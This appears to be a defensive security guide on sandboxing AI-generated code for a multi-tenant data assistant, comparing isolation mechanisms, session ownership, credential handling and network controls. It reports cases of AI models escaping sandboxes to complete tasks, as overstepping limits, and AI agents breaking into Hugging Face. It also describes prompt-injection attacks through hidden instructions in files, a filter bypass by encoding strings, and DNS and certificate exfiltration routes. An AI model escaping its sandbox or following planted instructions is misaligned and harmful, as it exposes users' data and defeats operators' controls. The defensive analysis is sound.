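The application itself has to refuse in step 3. Azure opens the existing session if it recognises an identifier and creates a new one if it doesn't, so it never rejects a wrong identifier. Microsoft also warns that anyone with a valid access token for a session pool (the group of sessions that an application draws on) can open any session in it, and that end users must never hold such a token.

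Microsoft recommends creating unpredictable identifiers with a cryptographic generator and warns against sequential numbers, which an attacker could guess. But it also suggests using the user's ID, which is a sequential number in many systems, so its advice is slightly inconsistent. A random identifier is safer because it makes guessing impractical if the ownership check fails. The application still needs that check, because identifiers leak through logs and web addresses. Microsoft also says the application must have complete control over how identifiers are created and used.

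Sample code is a likely source of mistakes. Cloudflare tells developers to derive the sandbox's name from the authenticated caller, but says its how-to guides read the name from the URL to keep the examples short. A developer who copies such an example into a real product lets visitors choose whose sandbox they enter.

For high-security services, AWS recommends giving each user or tenant a separate AWS identity, and calls this the strongest control. But it also says that AgentCore grants permission per agent runtime (one deployed agent), not per session, so separate identities seem to help only if each may call a different runtime. Maintaining separate runtimes is manageable for 20 tenants but laborious for 1,000 users, so the example service would still need its own table to separate the 50 users within a tenant.

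Logs can reveal when the check has failed. AWS records the calling identity and the session ID together, so an investigator can look for an identity entering a session that a different identity created. If all users share one identity, every record shows the same caller, and the application has to log the actual user. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns of a similar problem with the user ID that an application can attach to a request, which AgentCore treats as plain text and doesn't verify. The application should therefore take this ID from the login, never from what the browser sends.

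NVIDIA's red team found that real deployments often lack this kind of check, and missing access control was the most common failure in its tests. Several agents held credentials for individual users but answered any authorised user on the company's internal network. The testers could use an agent's legitimate access for their own purposes, and could often collect the credentials and use them elsewhere. A stronger sandbox would not have stopped someone from asking an agent to use its access for them. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack, and NVIDIA puts access control first in its list of recommended defences. Since these were companies' internal agents, the finding does not show how common the fault is in commercial data assistants.

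### From creation to deletion

A sandbox should start from a clean image (a stored copy of the software it needs), with no user's data in it. It can wait unassigned in a warm pool, but once it has received the analyst's spreadsheet, it belongs to her session and must never go back into the pool. Destroying it is simpler and far more reliable than wiping it for the next user, which would mean finding every file, variable and background process that hostile code might have left.

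The application also has to destroy the sandbox when a task doesn't finish normally. A sample project from AWS gives each task its own session and ends that session whether the task succeeds, fails or times out, or the user cancels it. Operators should also limit how many sessions one user can open, which AgentCore leaves to them.

Idle sandboxes need a time limit. AgentCore shuts down a session's microVM after 15 minutes without activity by default, or after eight hours in any case, and clears its memory. Microsoft suggests at most 15 minutes of inactivity for Azure sessions. An AgentCore session remains valid after its microVM shuts down, so if the analyst comes back after lunch, her old session ID still works and AWS starts a new microVM for it.

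Her files may come back too, depending on the settings. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced an option that saves up to 1 GB per session and attaches it to the new microVM. AWS deletes these files after 14 days without use, or when the customer updates the agent's version, according to *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime*. Each session can reach only its own storage.

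AWS customers can also attach their own file system, but this needs more care because every session then sees the same files. Ordinary file permissions won't separate the users, since all operations through one connection run under the same user ID. AWS suggests giving each session its own file names to avoid overwrites, but hostile code can ignore a naming convention. A shared file system is reasonable for reference data that sessions can only read. If sessions can write to it, they lose much of the isolation that separate microVMs provide.

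Products differ in what they keep by default and for how long, and some keep more than an operator might expect. Azure destroys a session after a period without requests. Anthropic saves an idle container after about five minutes and can restore it for up to 30 days after its creation. Vercel, a hosting company, saves a sandbox's files by default whenever it stops. Daytona, which also rents out sandboxes, keeps each one until the operator deletes it, unless the operator has marked it as temporary or set an automatic deletion time. An operator should check these settings before telling customers that their data disappears after each session. AWS's *Session management*, which covers AgentCore's own code interpreter, says that AWS cleans up the data when a session ends but also gives a 30-day retention period for session data. Operators may want to ask AWS which data the 30 days cover.

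**Saved files.** Restoring an entire disk also restores any settings file or software package that an attacker has altered. It is safer to save only the files the user wants, such as spreadsheets and charts, and put them into a clean sandbox next time. NVIDIA similarly advises avoiding persistent storage where possible and never letting code write to a place from which something will later run. The saved files can still be harmful. If the supplier's spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction, the model will read it again in the next session, although that session will start with untampered software.

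A saved disk must also stay with its owner. Cloudflare warns that reusing a sandbox name or a saved copy for someone else gives that person the earlier user's files, including any passwords in them. If the analyst wants to share her results with a colleague, the application should copy the files she selects into the colleague's sandbox.

A cache is a stored copy of data that an application expects to need again. A cache inside a sandbox should be deleted with the sandbox, but caches outside it are easier to overlook. If the service stores answers to common questions, it has to index them by user as well as by question. Otherwise, a colleague with narrower access rights could ask the same question as an analyst and receive her figures.

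**Memory.** Many assistants keep notes about a user for later conversations, usually outside the sandbox, so destroying the sandbox doesn't delete them. Like files, these notes need an owner and a deletion date. AWS advises customers to review what an agent has stored and to run exercises that plant false memories, to test whether users are isolated from each other. Even with perfect isolation, a false note can mislead the user it belongs to. The analyst should therefore be able to read and delete the assistant's notes about her, including any that came from a supplier's spreadsheet.

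## Choosing the isolation mechanism

A per-session sandbox keeps the analyst's data separate from everyone else's only if code cannot escape it. How often code escapes depends largely on how the operator builds the sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies: in a kernel shared with the host, in a language runtime, or in a separate kernel for each sandbox.

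Running the same program under each design shows how they differ. Suppose the analyst's program opens her spreadsheet and then, because of an instruction hidden in it, tries to open a file of database passwords on the host.

To open a file, Python makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel. The kernel finds the file, checks whether the program's account may read it, and returns a number that the program uses for later reads. In the single-process design, the program runs under the server's account, so the kernel opens both files.

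### Restricting an ordinary process

Linux lets a process give up rights before it runs anything risky. A small launcher can use two kernel features, Landlock to limit which folders it can access and seccomp to limit which system calls it can make. It then starts Python, which inherits both limits and cannot lift them. The host kernel lets the program open the spreadsheet, which is in an allowed folder, but blocks any attempt to read the passwords.

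The limits also cover any programs the code starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that a check inside the application does not cover them.

With this mechanism, the host kernel enforces the boundary, and every sandbox on the machine shares that kernel. A kernel flaw would break the boundary, and so would a careless rule, because the host's files are still present and only the rules keep the program away from them. Python packages run normally unless they need a forbidden system call, and the host needs no special hardware.

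The main attraction is speed. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a tool of this type for AI agents, designed to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. It argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python program that runs for only 50 milliseconds.

### Containers

A container runtime (Docker uses one named runc) creates a container by having the kernel set up *namespaces*, which give the program its own file tree, process list and network, and *cgroups*, which cap its memory and processor time. The host kernel looks for the spreadsheet in the container's file tree and opens it. The password file isn't in that tree, so the kernel reports that it doesn't exist. This is safer than a set of rules because anything the operator forgets to add to the container stays out of the program's reach.

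The host's kernel still does the lookups, however. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) describes two well-known ways this has gone wrong. Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw from 2022, let an unprivileged program change files it should only have been able to read. Leaky Vessels, a flaw in runc from 2024, left a reference to the host's file system open, so a container could start with a host folder as its working directory.

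Containers run nearly all Linux software. They can also use graphics processors (GPUs), which matters for packages such as the machine-learning library PyTorch. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that the sandboxes the AI company DeepSeek uses to train and test its models include containers for GPU tasks.

### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program. gVisor intercepts the program's request to open the spreadsheet and passes it to the Sentry, which handles it in place of the host kernel. If the file is on the host, a companion process named Gofer forwards the request there, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025). The password file is not among the files that Gofer serves, so the request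 for it fails.

All the sandboxes still share the host kernel, but generated code can reach only the part of it that the Sentry and Gofer use. To escape, an attacker would usually need a flaw in the Sentry and then another in Gofer or the host kernel.

The Sentry does not support every system call, so some programs that run in Docker fail in gVisor. *Sandlock* mentions problems with build tools. Data analysis code seems much less likely to fail. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 data science scripts in gVisor sandboxes, with packages that included pandas, scikit-learn and PyTorch. gVisor also doesn't need virtualization hardware, so it works on ordinary rented cloud servers.

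### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own complete Linux kernel, the *guest kernel*, which receives the program's request. The guest kernel finds the spreadsheet on a virtual disk and, if the contents are not yet in memory, requests blocks from the disk by number. A program on the host, the *virtual machine monitor* (Firecracker, for example), fetches those blocks from a disk file through the host kernel.

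The password file is not on the virtual disk. Even an attacker who takes over the guest kernel can only request blocks from that disk, because the host never accepts requests to open files by name.

The processor's virtualization features, the virtual machine monitor, and KVM (the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines) together enforce this boundary. Code must exploit a flaw in one of them to escape. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives Firecracker's small number of simulated devices as one reason for choosing it, since fewer devices mean less host code handling requests from hostile software. Teams that already use containers can get the same protection from Kata Containers, which starts each container in a lightweight virtual machine.

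Moore and Zenla object that KVM is part of the host's Linux kernel, so the operator still has to trust that kernel. They also cite published attacks that work through the operations Kata and Firecracker forward to the host kernel. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product that doesn't use KVM, but their point is fair. A microVM greatly reduces the host kernel's exposure to untrusted code but doesn't eliminate it.

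MicroVMs run ordinary Linux packages without changes, but the host needs a processor with virtualization features. Most cloud servers are already virtual machines, so the provider has to pass those features through or rent out a whole physical machine. Firecracker supports few devices, so a team that needs GPUs should check that they are supported before choosing it.

### WebAssembly on the server and in the browser

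Browser makers introduced WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, in 2017. A WebAssembly program has a block of memory and whatever functions the surrounding application supplies, as *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) explains. It cannot make system calls. To run Python in WebAssembly, developers compile the Python interpreter to WebAssembly and run the AI-generated code in that interpreter.

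On the server, the interpreter requests the spreadsheet through WASI, a standard set of functions for files and other system services. The WebAssembly runtime checks whether the operator has granted access to the spreadsheet's folder, then opens the file with an ordinary system call. It rejects the request for the passwords. The runtime enforces the isolation, while the sandboxes share the host kernel and sometimes a single process. Isolation would fail if a bug let a program read outside its block of memory, or if a supplied function did more than the operator intended.

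**In the browser.** Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, lets the application run the generated program in the analyst's browser. The program opens a copy of the spreadsheet in the browser tab's memory and cannot reach the password file, which is on another computer. NVIDIA recommends this design because malicious code does not affect the server or other users, and the operator saves computing capacity.

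A browser flaw could expose the analyst's computer. Her login is also at risk, though less obviously. Python code in Pyodide can call JavaScript functions (*WgPy*, 2025), so if the application runs generated code in the same web page as the rest of the service, an injected program could send requests using her login. The operator should load the generated code from a separate web address that has no access to her login.

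Packages are the bigger limitation. Pyodide can install many packages that contain compiled code, but *WgPy* notes that PyTorch and TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, contain so much of it that moving them to a browser isn't easy. Users also have to download 6.4 MB for the interpreter, plus each package. Pyodide's developers report that it runs code three to five times slower than ordinary Python, according to *Pluot* (2026).

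Published speeds for WebAssembly outside the browser vary widely. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) reports that a set of numerical programs ran 24% slower than native code under WAMR, a small runtime. *Bringing Managed Language Support to WebAssembly with External Library Linking* (2026) tested two Python libraries in an interpreter inside WasmEdge, a server runtime. Calling ordinary Python over a network connection instead was, on average, 449 times faster for one library and 689 times faster for the other. Pyodide's far smaller penalty suggests that much of this gap comes from the specific setup, so a team considering Python in WebAssembly on a server should time its own programs first.

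### What a shared kernel puts at risk

Hostile code in an ordinary container can make requests directly to the kernel that also serves every other sandbox on the host. According to *Aquifer* (2026), a single kernel vulnerability can compromise every tenant on a server. On a host in the example service, that means 25 sandboxes.

This also shows why a fixed escape rate, such as the 1% in the earlier calculation, is wrong. A published, working attack on the Linux kernel may work from every container on an unpatched host. The escape rate could rise from almost zero to almost 100% within a day and stay there until the operator updates every host. In a microVM, the same attack on the guest kernel gives the attacker full control of a machine that contains one session's files.

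Moore and Zenla examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that their virtual machines would have stopped all of them. This is good evidence that separate kernels protect against this class of flaw. Moore and Zenla left out flaws specific to other kinds of isolation, so their result is weak evidence about how often virtual machines fail in other ways.

Opinions differ on gVisor. In *Nanvix*, Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) group it with containers, because applications still share the host's kernel, and regard virtual machines as the gold standard for cloud security. Podala Narasimha presents gVisor and Kata as two mature options for generated code. The disagreement is partly about what counts as sharing. A flaw in the host kernel's handling of a system call could expose a container host, but not a gVisor host if the Sentry handles that call by itself. I expect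 gVisor to stop many kernel attacks but not all, and a microVM to stop most of the rest.

A shared kernel also lets users slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one memory-intensive program, then added a similar one every ten minutes, up to seven. The first program slowed down in both ordinary containers and gVisor because all the programs were waiting for the same locks in the host kernel. Firecracker's performance didn't change because it had mapped its memory when the virtual machine started and didn't need to keep requesting more from the host.

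Some operators compromise by giving each tenant a virtual machine and running that tenant's containers inside it. A kernel flaw would then expose at most the analyst's 50 colleagues, and no other company. Segarra and colleagues point out that such a machine is hard to size, because a fixed size wastes some memory, and adding memory or a processor on demand takes more than 80 milliseconds while a user waits.

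Programs running on separate kernels can still share a processor. An attacker can sometimes infer another program's data from its effects on the shared hardware, such as changes in timing. This is called a *side-channel attack*. Segarra and colleagues say that hosts should therefore neither run different tenants on processor cores that share internal state nor merge identical memory pages across tenants to save memory.

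### How long a sandbox takes to start

Two recent studies each timed several of these mechanisms on a single machine. Segarra and colleagues measured the time from sending a tiny web request to receiving the reply, with no sandbox already running. They ran this test 1,000 times on a 20-core Intel server with 32 GB of memory. Moore and Zenla timed a complete container start, with the software image already on the machine, and averaged five runs on an 8-core Intel server with 16 GB.

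| Mechanism | Segarra and colleagues, April 2026 (median) | Moore and Zenla, January 2025 (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | not tested |
| Docker container | not tested | 572 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 684 ms |
| Kata Containers | not tested | 1,913 ms |
| Firecracker, full start | 1,055 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | not tested |

The columns are not comparable with each other because the second includes the work of Docker or a similar container manager. Firecracker's developers reported a much faster start in their original 2020 paper, but Moore and Zenla explain that this figure covered only the virtual machine's boot.

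A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a running machine's memory. Restoring one skips the boot and makes Firecracker start faster than gVisor in the first column. The common objection that microVMs start slowly therefore applies only to a full boot. The median also doesn't show gVisor's slowest starts. About one in 100 took 1,186 milliseconds or longer, which is slower than a typical full Firecracker boot.

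None of these tests loaded data-analysis packages, which can take longer than starting the sandbox. Sivaraman and colleagues imported pandas, PyTorch and the language-processing library NLTK, one at a time, in gVisor sandboxes on a 96-core AMD server. Each import took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds if Python had to compile the package first, and 1.0 to 2.8 seconds otherwise. Restoring a snapshot that already contained the package took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. A sandbox with all three packages took 17.4 seconds if the host had to download the software image, and the download accounted for most of that time.

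For the analyst, preparation matters more than the choice between gVisor and Firecracker. Putting every package in one snapshot isn't ideal either, because larger snapshots take longer to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues measured a restore time of about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so 100 MB of packages would take 0.63 seconds. Their system keeps 33 snapshots with different sets of packages and picks the one that should be ready soonest. It prepared a sandbox in 0.77 seconds on average, compared with about 4.9 seconds from a single large image. For scripts unlike those the snapshots were designed for, the average rose to 1.86 seconds.

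Operators have to be careful about what goes into a snapshot. Segarra and colleagues warn that a snapshot shared by several tenants must contain no tenant's code and no system state that such code has influenced. Each restored machine also needs fresh random numbers, since machines from the same snapshot could otherwise generate the same secret keys. Sivaraman and colleagues note that some packages alter others when they load, so a program may behave differently because of a package it didn't import.

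### Memory and running speed

An idle container needs little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that containers in which a language model carries out general tasks each use about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at peak.

MicroVMs need more memory than containers because each has its own kernel and its own cache of recently used files. Huang and colleagues fit up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one DeepSeek server. Their servers average about 1.6 TB of memory, or roughly 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. The two types do different work, so the comparison is not like-for-like, and most of these sandboxes are idle at any moment while they wait for the model. Still, the figures suggest that a fourfold difference is realistic in production. Restoring microVMs from a snapshot reduces the gap, because the host can then load just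 the parts of memory that the program uses.

Once a program is running, how much isolation slows it depends on how often it calls the kernel. Arithmetic requires very few kernel calls. In Moore and Zenla's prime-number test, Docker, gVisor and Kata all reached about 367 operations per second. Firecracker reached only half that, which they attribute to how their container software assigned processor cores to it.

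A web server uses the kernel constantly, and for that workload the same study measured 15 milliseconds with Docker and 220 with gVisor. For AI agents in a healthcare company, *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor slowed sequential file reads by about 20–40% and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. A call to the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the added delay. The analyst's program reads one file and then calculates, so it is closer to the prime-number test than to a web server.

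A server can also start only a limited number of sandboxes per second. Segarra and colleagues replayed a minute of real cloud traffic in which every request needed a new sandbox. Their server could sustain about 9 starts per second with gVisor, 43 with Firecracker and 4,310 with ordinary processes. The example service starts 400 sessions an hour, or one every nine seconds, so any of these would be fast enough. A service with many thousands of users that created a sandbox for every run could reach gVisor's limit.

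### What large providers chose

Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers, with a new file system for each session. Anthropic says this is meant to protect its own infrastructure and keep tenants apart. It trusts gVisor and seccomp because skilled attackers were testing them long before AI agents existed, so it focused its review on the newer parts it had built around them. Its experience supports that decision, since the standard isolation software has been dependable across its products, while a network proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed. But this argument favors mature software in general and would justify Firecracker just as well.

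AWS already gave each AgentCore session its own microVM, and in June 2026 it launched Lambda MicroVMs. The service runs each user's session in a Firecracker microVM, restores it from a snapshot and preserves its state for up to eight hours. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* explains that AWS launched it because conventional virtual machines take minutes to start and containers need a lot of extra hardening before they can run untrusted code.

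Microsoft isolates each dynamic session in Azure with Hyper-V, its virtualization software. It designed the service for untrusted code, including code from language models. Python sessions come with NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn. Microsoft limits each execution to 220 seconds, which is plenty for a chart but too short for many machine-learning jobs.

DeepSeek gives its researchers containers for most software-engineering tasks, microVMs for security-sensitive tasks, and full virtual machines for work that needs a complete operating system, such as Android. For short, self-contained tasks, it reuses containers and cleans up between tasks as best it can. Reusing containers this way may be reasonable when the only untrusted party is the company's own model, but the example service should not do it for customers.

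Coding agents on a personal computer pose a different problem because they serve one user and the aim is to protect that user's machine. Restarting a virtual machine all day is a nuisance, and the agent needs the user's files to be useful. Claude Code therefore relies on process restrictions, whereas Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine. For coding agents, NVIDIA considers limits on network access and file changes mandatory and strongly recommends a separate kernel. I would make a separate kernel the default for a service with many tenants.

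### Matching the mechanism to the service

Customers' skill is becoming a poor guide to attacker strength, because the model writes the code. Few retail analysts know how to attack a kernel, but an unskilled user, or someone who hides an instruction in a spreadsheet, might now have a skilled attacker's help. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox just to complete a task. Prasakis cites the case in which OpenAI's agents found and combined several vulnerabilities, left their sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He describes this as a failure of network controls, so it isn't evidence that kernels are easy to break.

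Whoever runs the hosts also has to keep them up to date. With containers, a late kernel update leaves every tenant exposed, so a small team has a good reason to buy a managed service. A team that prefers its own servers can change its isolation mechanism later. Podala Narasimha shows that in Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many servers, one setting selects gVisor or Kata, provided the servers support the one chosen.

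The example service needs ordinary data packages and sessions of under an hour, and it must keep 20 companies' data apart. MicroVMs restored from a snapshot suit it best, and a managed service is the easiest way to get them. gVisor is a good second choice if the operator's servers lack virtualization support. None of these mechanisms limits what code can do with a password or network connection that the operator puts inside the sandbox.

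| Attacker to plan for | Packages | Session length | Who runs the hosts | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and copied attacks by staff who may all see the same data | Standard Python packages | One short run | The operator | Process restrictions |
| Mistakes and copied attacks by staff who may all see the same data | Any Linux package | Minutes to hours | The operator | Ordinary container |
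| Hostile customers | Common data packages | Minutes to hours | The operator, on cloud servers without virtualization support | gVisor |
| Hostile customers who may have a new kernel attack | Any Linux package that doesn't need a GPU | Minutes to hours | The operator, on servers with virtualization support | Firecracker or Kata, from a snapshot where possible |
| Hostile customers who may have a new kernel attack | The provider's packages or a custom image | Up to the provider's limit | A cloud provider | Managed microVM or Hyper-V session |
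| Hostile customers | PyTorch on a GPU | Hours | The operator, with separate servers for each tenant | Container on that tenant's own server |
| Hostile customers, if the code needs only data that the user may already see | pandas and charts, without PyTorch | While the browser tab is open | The user | Pyodide in the browser |

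## Closing the paths a sandbox leaves open

Suppose the example service runs every session in its own microVM and no code escapes. The assistant has to compare spreadsheets with stored sales records, so a developer puts the database password into every microVM as an environment variable. Code in any session can then use that password to access the records of all 20 tenants.

The analyst uploads the supplier's spreadsheet, which contains the hidden instruction. The resulting program reads the password, logs in to the database and requests every record. The password is valid, so the database returns them. The blast radius is again all 1,000 users, even though the program never escapes the sandbox.

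A malicious user can have the program print the records in its answer. An attacker who plants a hidden instruction never sees that answer, so they need another way to get the data out of the sandbox. Limiting what a credential can access works against both attackers, while limiting network access does little against the malicious user. An operator who has time for only one should limit the credentials.

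### How code got a credential out of an isolated session

A credential can be inside a sandbox even if no developer copied it there. On AWS's AgentCore, a developer can attach an *execution role*, a set of AWS permissions, to a code interpreter so that generated code can fetch files from storage. AWS described the interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external network access", but code in that mode could still read from AWS's storage service. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* concluded that the role's credentials had to be somewhere inside the session.

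The researchers found temporary credentials for the role in the microVM's metadata service, which gives programs information about the machine they run on. AgentCore rejected any code that contained either of two strings used to reach this service, but the researchers got around the filter by encoding the strings or assembling them while the program ran. A program can get around a ban on the word "max" the same way.

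The credentials also worked outside the sandbox. The researchers used them to call an AWS service that code inside the session could not reach, because the network restriction applied to the microVM, not the credentials. Sonrai Security sent its commands directly to the interpreter, so the test did not measure how easily an attacker could get a language model to write them. This limitation matters little to an operator who already assumes that some generated code will be hostile.

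AWS replied that this was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for giving the role only the permissions it needs, but it added a page about credentials to the AgentCore developer guide. For AgentCore Runtime, the part of the platform that hosts whole agents, AWS now warns that any code in the microVM can obtain the role's credentials.

AWS has a point, since it cannot know which permissions a customer's code needs, and stolen credentials are useless if their role has no permissions. But a customer who had read "complete isolation" could reasonably have assumed that AWS had dealt with this risk.

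AWS also advises that an execution role should never have more permissions than the people who can invoke it. In the example service, one role would run code for 20 companies, and no customer record is open to all of them. Under this rule, the role should have no access to customer records.

Theft of this kind is hard to spot afterwards. AWS's activity log attributes the thief's actions to the interpreter, so they look much like normal use. The log also omits calls to the interpreter by default.

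### Giving code the user's own rights

Suppose the analyst asks the assistant to compare her spreadsheet with her own sales from last year. The service could handle the request like this:

1. The database password stays in the control plane, in a secrets manager (a service that stores passwords and releases them only to authorised programs). The sandbox has no copy in its files, environment variables or snapshot.
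2. The server checks the analyst's login and confirms that the session belongs to her. It then requests a token that expires within minutes and permits only what she may do herself.
3. The code reads data with that token, and the database rejects requests for anyone else's records.
4. For anything her token does not cover, the code sends a request to a small service outside the sandbox, which checks the request and performs the operation itself.
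5. The server revokes the token when the task ends, whether or not it succeeded.

Developers often get the first step wrong by following the usual advice to put secrets in environment variables, which keeps them off disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable if only the operator's own code runs in that environment, but generated code can print the variables. Its red team also found tokens in configuration files, command histories and code repositories, often because command-line tools had saved them there.

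For the second and third steps, AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a worked example with a sales and a finance department. The user's signed login token includes her department. AWS's token service checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended application, then issues database credentials that last 15 minutes. AWS checks each request made with these credentials against the user's department and refuses access to another department's records. The agent's own role does not allow it to read the database, only to request this exchange.

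The common alternative is to give the agent a broad credential and filter each query so that it returns only the user's rows. AWS warns that one bug or successful prompt injection then exposes the full dataset. Sanitization has the same weakness, because both put the restriction in code that an attacker can influence.

The token should be as narrow as the data allows. If the example service issued one token per tenant, a stolen token would expose 50 users' data, whereas a per-user token would expose only the analyst's. AWS's example narrows access only to the department, although the same method works with other attributes. Its document search cannot enforce the department filter, so the agent's code has to add it. AWS suggests separate document collections for stricter isolation.

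In AWS's design, the agent receives the login token and exchanges it for credentials. If generated code runs in the same environment as the agent, it could take the token and use it elsewhere. It would be safer for the example service's control plane to make the exchange and pass only the credentials to the sandbox.

Privileged operations need the small service in step 4. For example, the analyst may be allowed to see her region's total but not each colleague's sales. The service can offer one operation that accepts a region and a date range, takes the analyst's identity from the server's records, and returns the total. Sonrai Security recommends the same design for AgentCore, with a function that has fixed operations and that the agent can call only with certain parameters. Hostile code can still send odd values, so the service has to check every parameter. But a developer can review a service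 with three operations far more thoroughly than one that accepts any SQL.

Often the code doesn't need a credential. If the server can determine which records a question requires, it can fetch them with the analyst's permissions and copy them into the sandbox before the code runs.

### Adding the key outside the sandbox

When sandboxed code has to call an outside service that requires a key, the host can add the key after the request leaves the sandbox. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes how Vercel does this. A firewall on the host, outside the microVM, decrypts requests to destinations the developer has chosen, adds the key, and encrypts them again. The key never enters the sandbox, so the code can't copy it for later use.

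The code can still use the key during the session. If the key permits deletion, hostile code can send a deletion request, and the firewall will add the key to it. The operator has to limit either what the key permits or which requests receive it.

A developer can tell Vercel's firewall to add the key only to certain requests, such as those for one part of a service. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that other requests to the same destination still go through without the key. To block them, the developer has to add a final rule that rejects everything else.

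The component that holds the keys also becomes a target. Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents in microVMs, keeps keys in a proxy on the host. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, a researcher at Endor Labs found that a changed third-party add-on could make the proxy send keys to destinations the developer never approved. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026, and there is no confirmation of widespread attacks. The microVM wasn't at fault, but a leaked GitHub key could still have exposed every private project it could open.

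### Closing the network, including name lookups

The password theft in Anthropic's exercise succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. It needed both a readable password file and an open route to an outside address. An operator should remove both, since either control can fail.

Operators should block all network access by default and allow only the destinations a task needs. Products often do the opposite, as Vercel does by giving a new sandbox unrestricted internet access unless the developer chooses otherwise. Once a developer lists allowed destinations, Cloudflare's sandboxes block all others (Cloudflare, 2026). These rules have to operate outside the sandbox, or hostile code could switch them off.

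When an operator enforced such limits with a narrow list, NVIDIA's testers could not open a direct connection to the agent's machine and had to do everything through the chat. This slowed their attacks and made them less reliable, but did not stop them.

Even when ordinary connections are blocked, sandboxed code may be able to use the domain name system (DNS), which turns a website's name into a numerical address. A lookup can pass through several servers before it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. If an attacker owns the domain, the code can put stolen data in the name it looks up, and the attacker can put instructions in the reply. A password fits in a single lookup, though sending a large spreadsheet this way is slow.

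The security company BeyondTrust found that AgentCore's sandbox mode allowed such lookups. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that BeyondTrust's researchers used them to control a session from outside and could extract any stored data that the execution role had permission to read. Together with Sonrai Security's finding, this suggests that code from a poisoned document could have sent the role's credentials to someone with no account.

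BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. Amazon considered it intended behaviour and told customers who need complete isolation to use a private network they control, with a firewall for name lookups. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, AWS said it would change its description of sandbox mode instead of fixing the behaviour. Customers who chose the mode because of the old description may still be relying on it.

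Vercel's strictest setting blocks everything, including name lookups, and a list of allowed domains limits lookups to those domains. But a policy that lists only IP address ranges leaves lookups unrestricted. Vercel warns that this happens even when the ranges cover only a private network, which a developer could easily mistake for a very strict policy.

The server can install packages and copy in the spreadsheet while the network is open, then close the network before generated code starts. It has to confirm that the change succeeded, because an update to a running sandbox can fail. Starting with the network closed is simpler, and the example service can do this because its packages are already in the snapshot and the host can deliver the spreadsheet.

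### What an allowed destination permits

Hostile code can use everything that an allowlisted destination offers. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, which needed access to Anthropic's own API to work. In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read the user's other files and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The network proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was an approved destination.

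Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. The proxy also blocks settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere for the code. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers had no way to distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

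A hosted service can make the same check outside the sandbox, where hostile code cannot interfere with it, because its host can identify which sandbox sent each request. A firewall that replaces the key on every request to the destination would also defeat this attack. If it adds a key only to some requests, the attacker's key may get through on the others.

| Destination | Why the code might need it | What else it might permit | Safer arrangement |
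|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's interface | It doesn't, because the control plane calls the model | Uploads to an attacker's account | Leave it off the list |
| File storage | To fetch the spreadsheet and save the chart | Access to other users' files, or uploads to storage that an attacker rents from the same provider | One storage area, with a token for that session |
| Package registry | To install a library | Downloads of hostile code, or a route to the internet through the registry's server | Install packages when building the snapshot |
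| Database | To read last year's sales | Any query that the credential allows | A token with the user's rights, or a service with fixed operations |

An allowed name does not always lead to the expected website. According to Vercel, its firewall normally checks only the name a program gives at the start of an encrypted connection. The program can give a different name inside the encrypted part, and if both websites share hosting infrastructure, the request may reach the other website instead. Many hosts reject such requests, but the firewall doesn't by default. Vercel suggests allowing names that serve a single purpose, or having the firewall decrypt the traffic and set the inner name itself.

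In October 2026, the AI security company AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that let code send data out through an approved server. Computers can use digital certificates to prove their identity when they set up an encrypted connection. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the researchers designed a certificate that made an approved server contact a machine the attacker controlled when the server checked it. The data left in that request, so the sandbox never contacted the attacker's machine directly.

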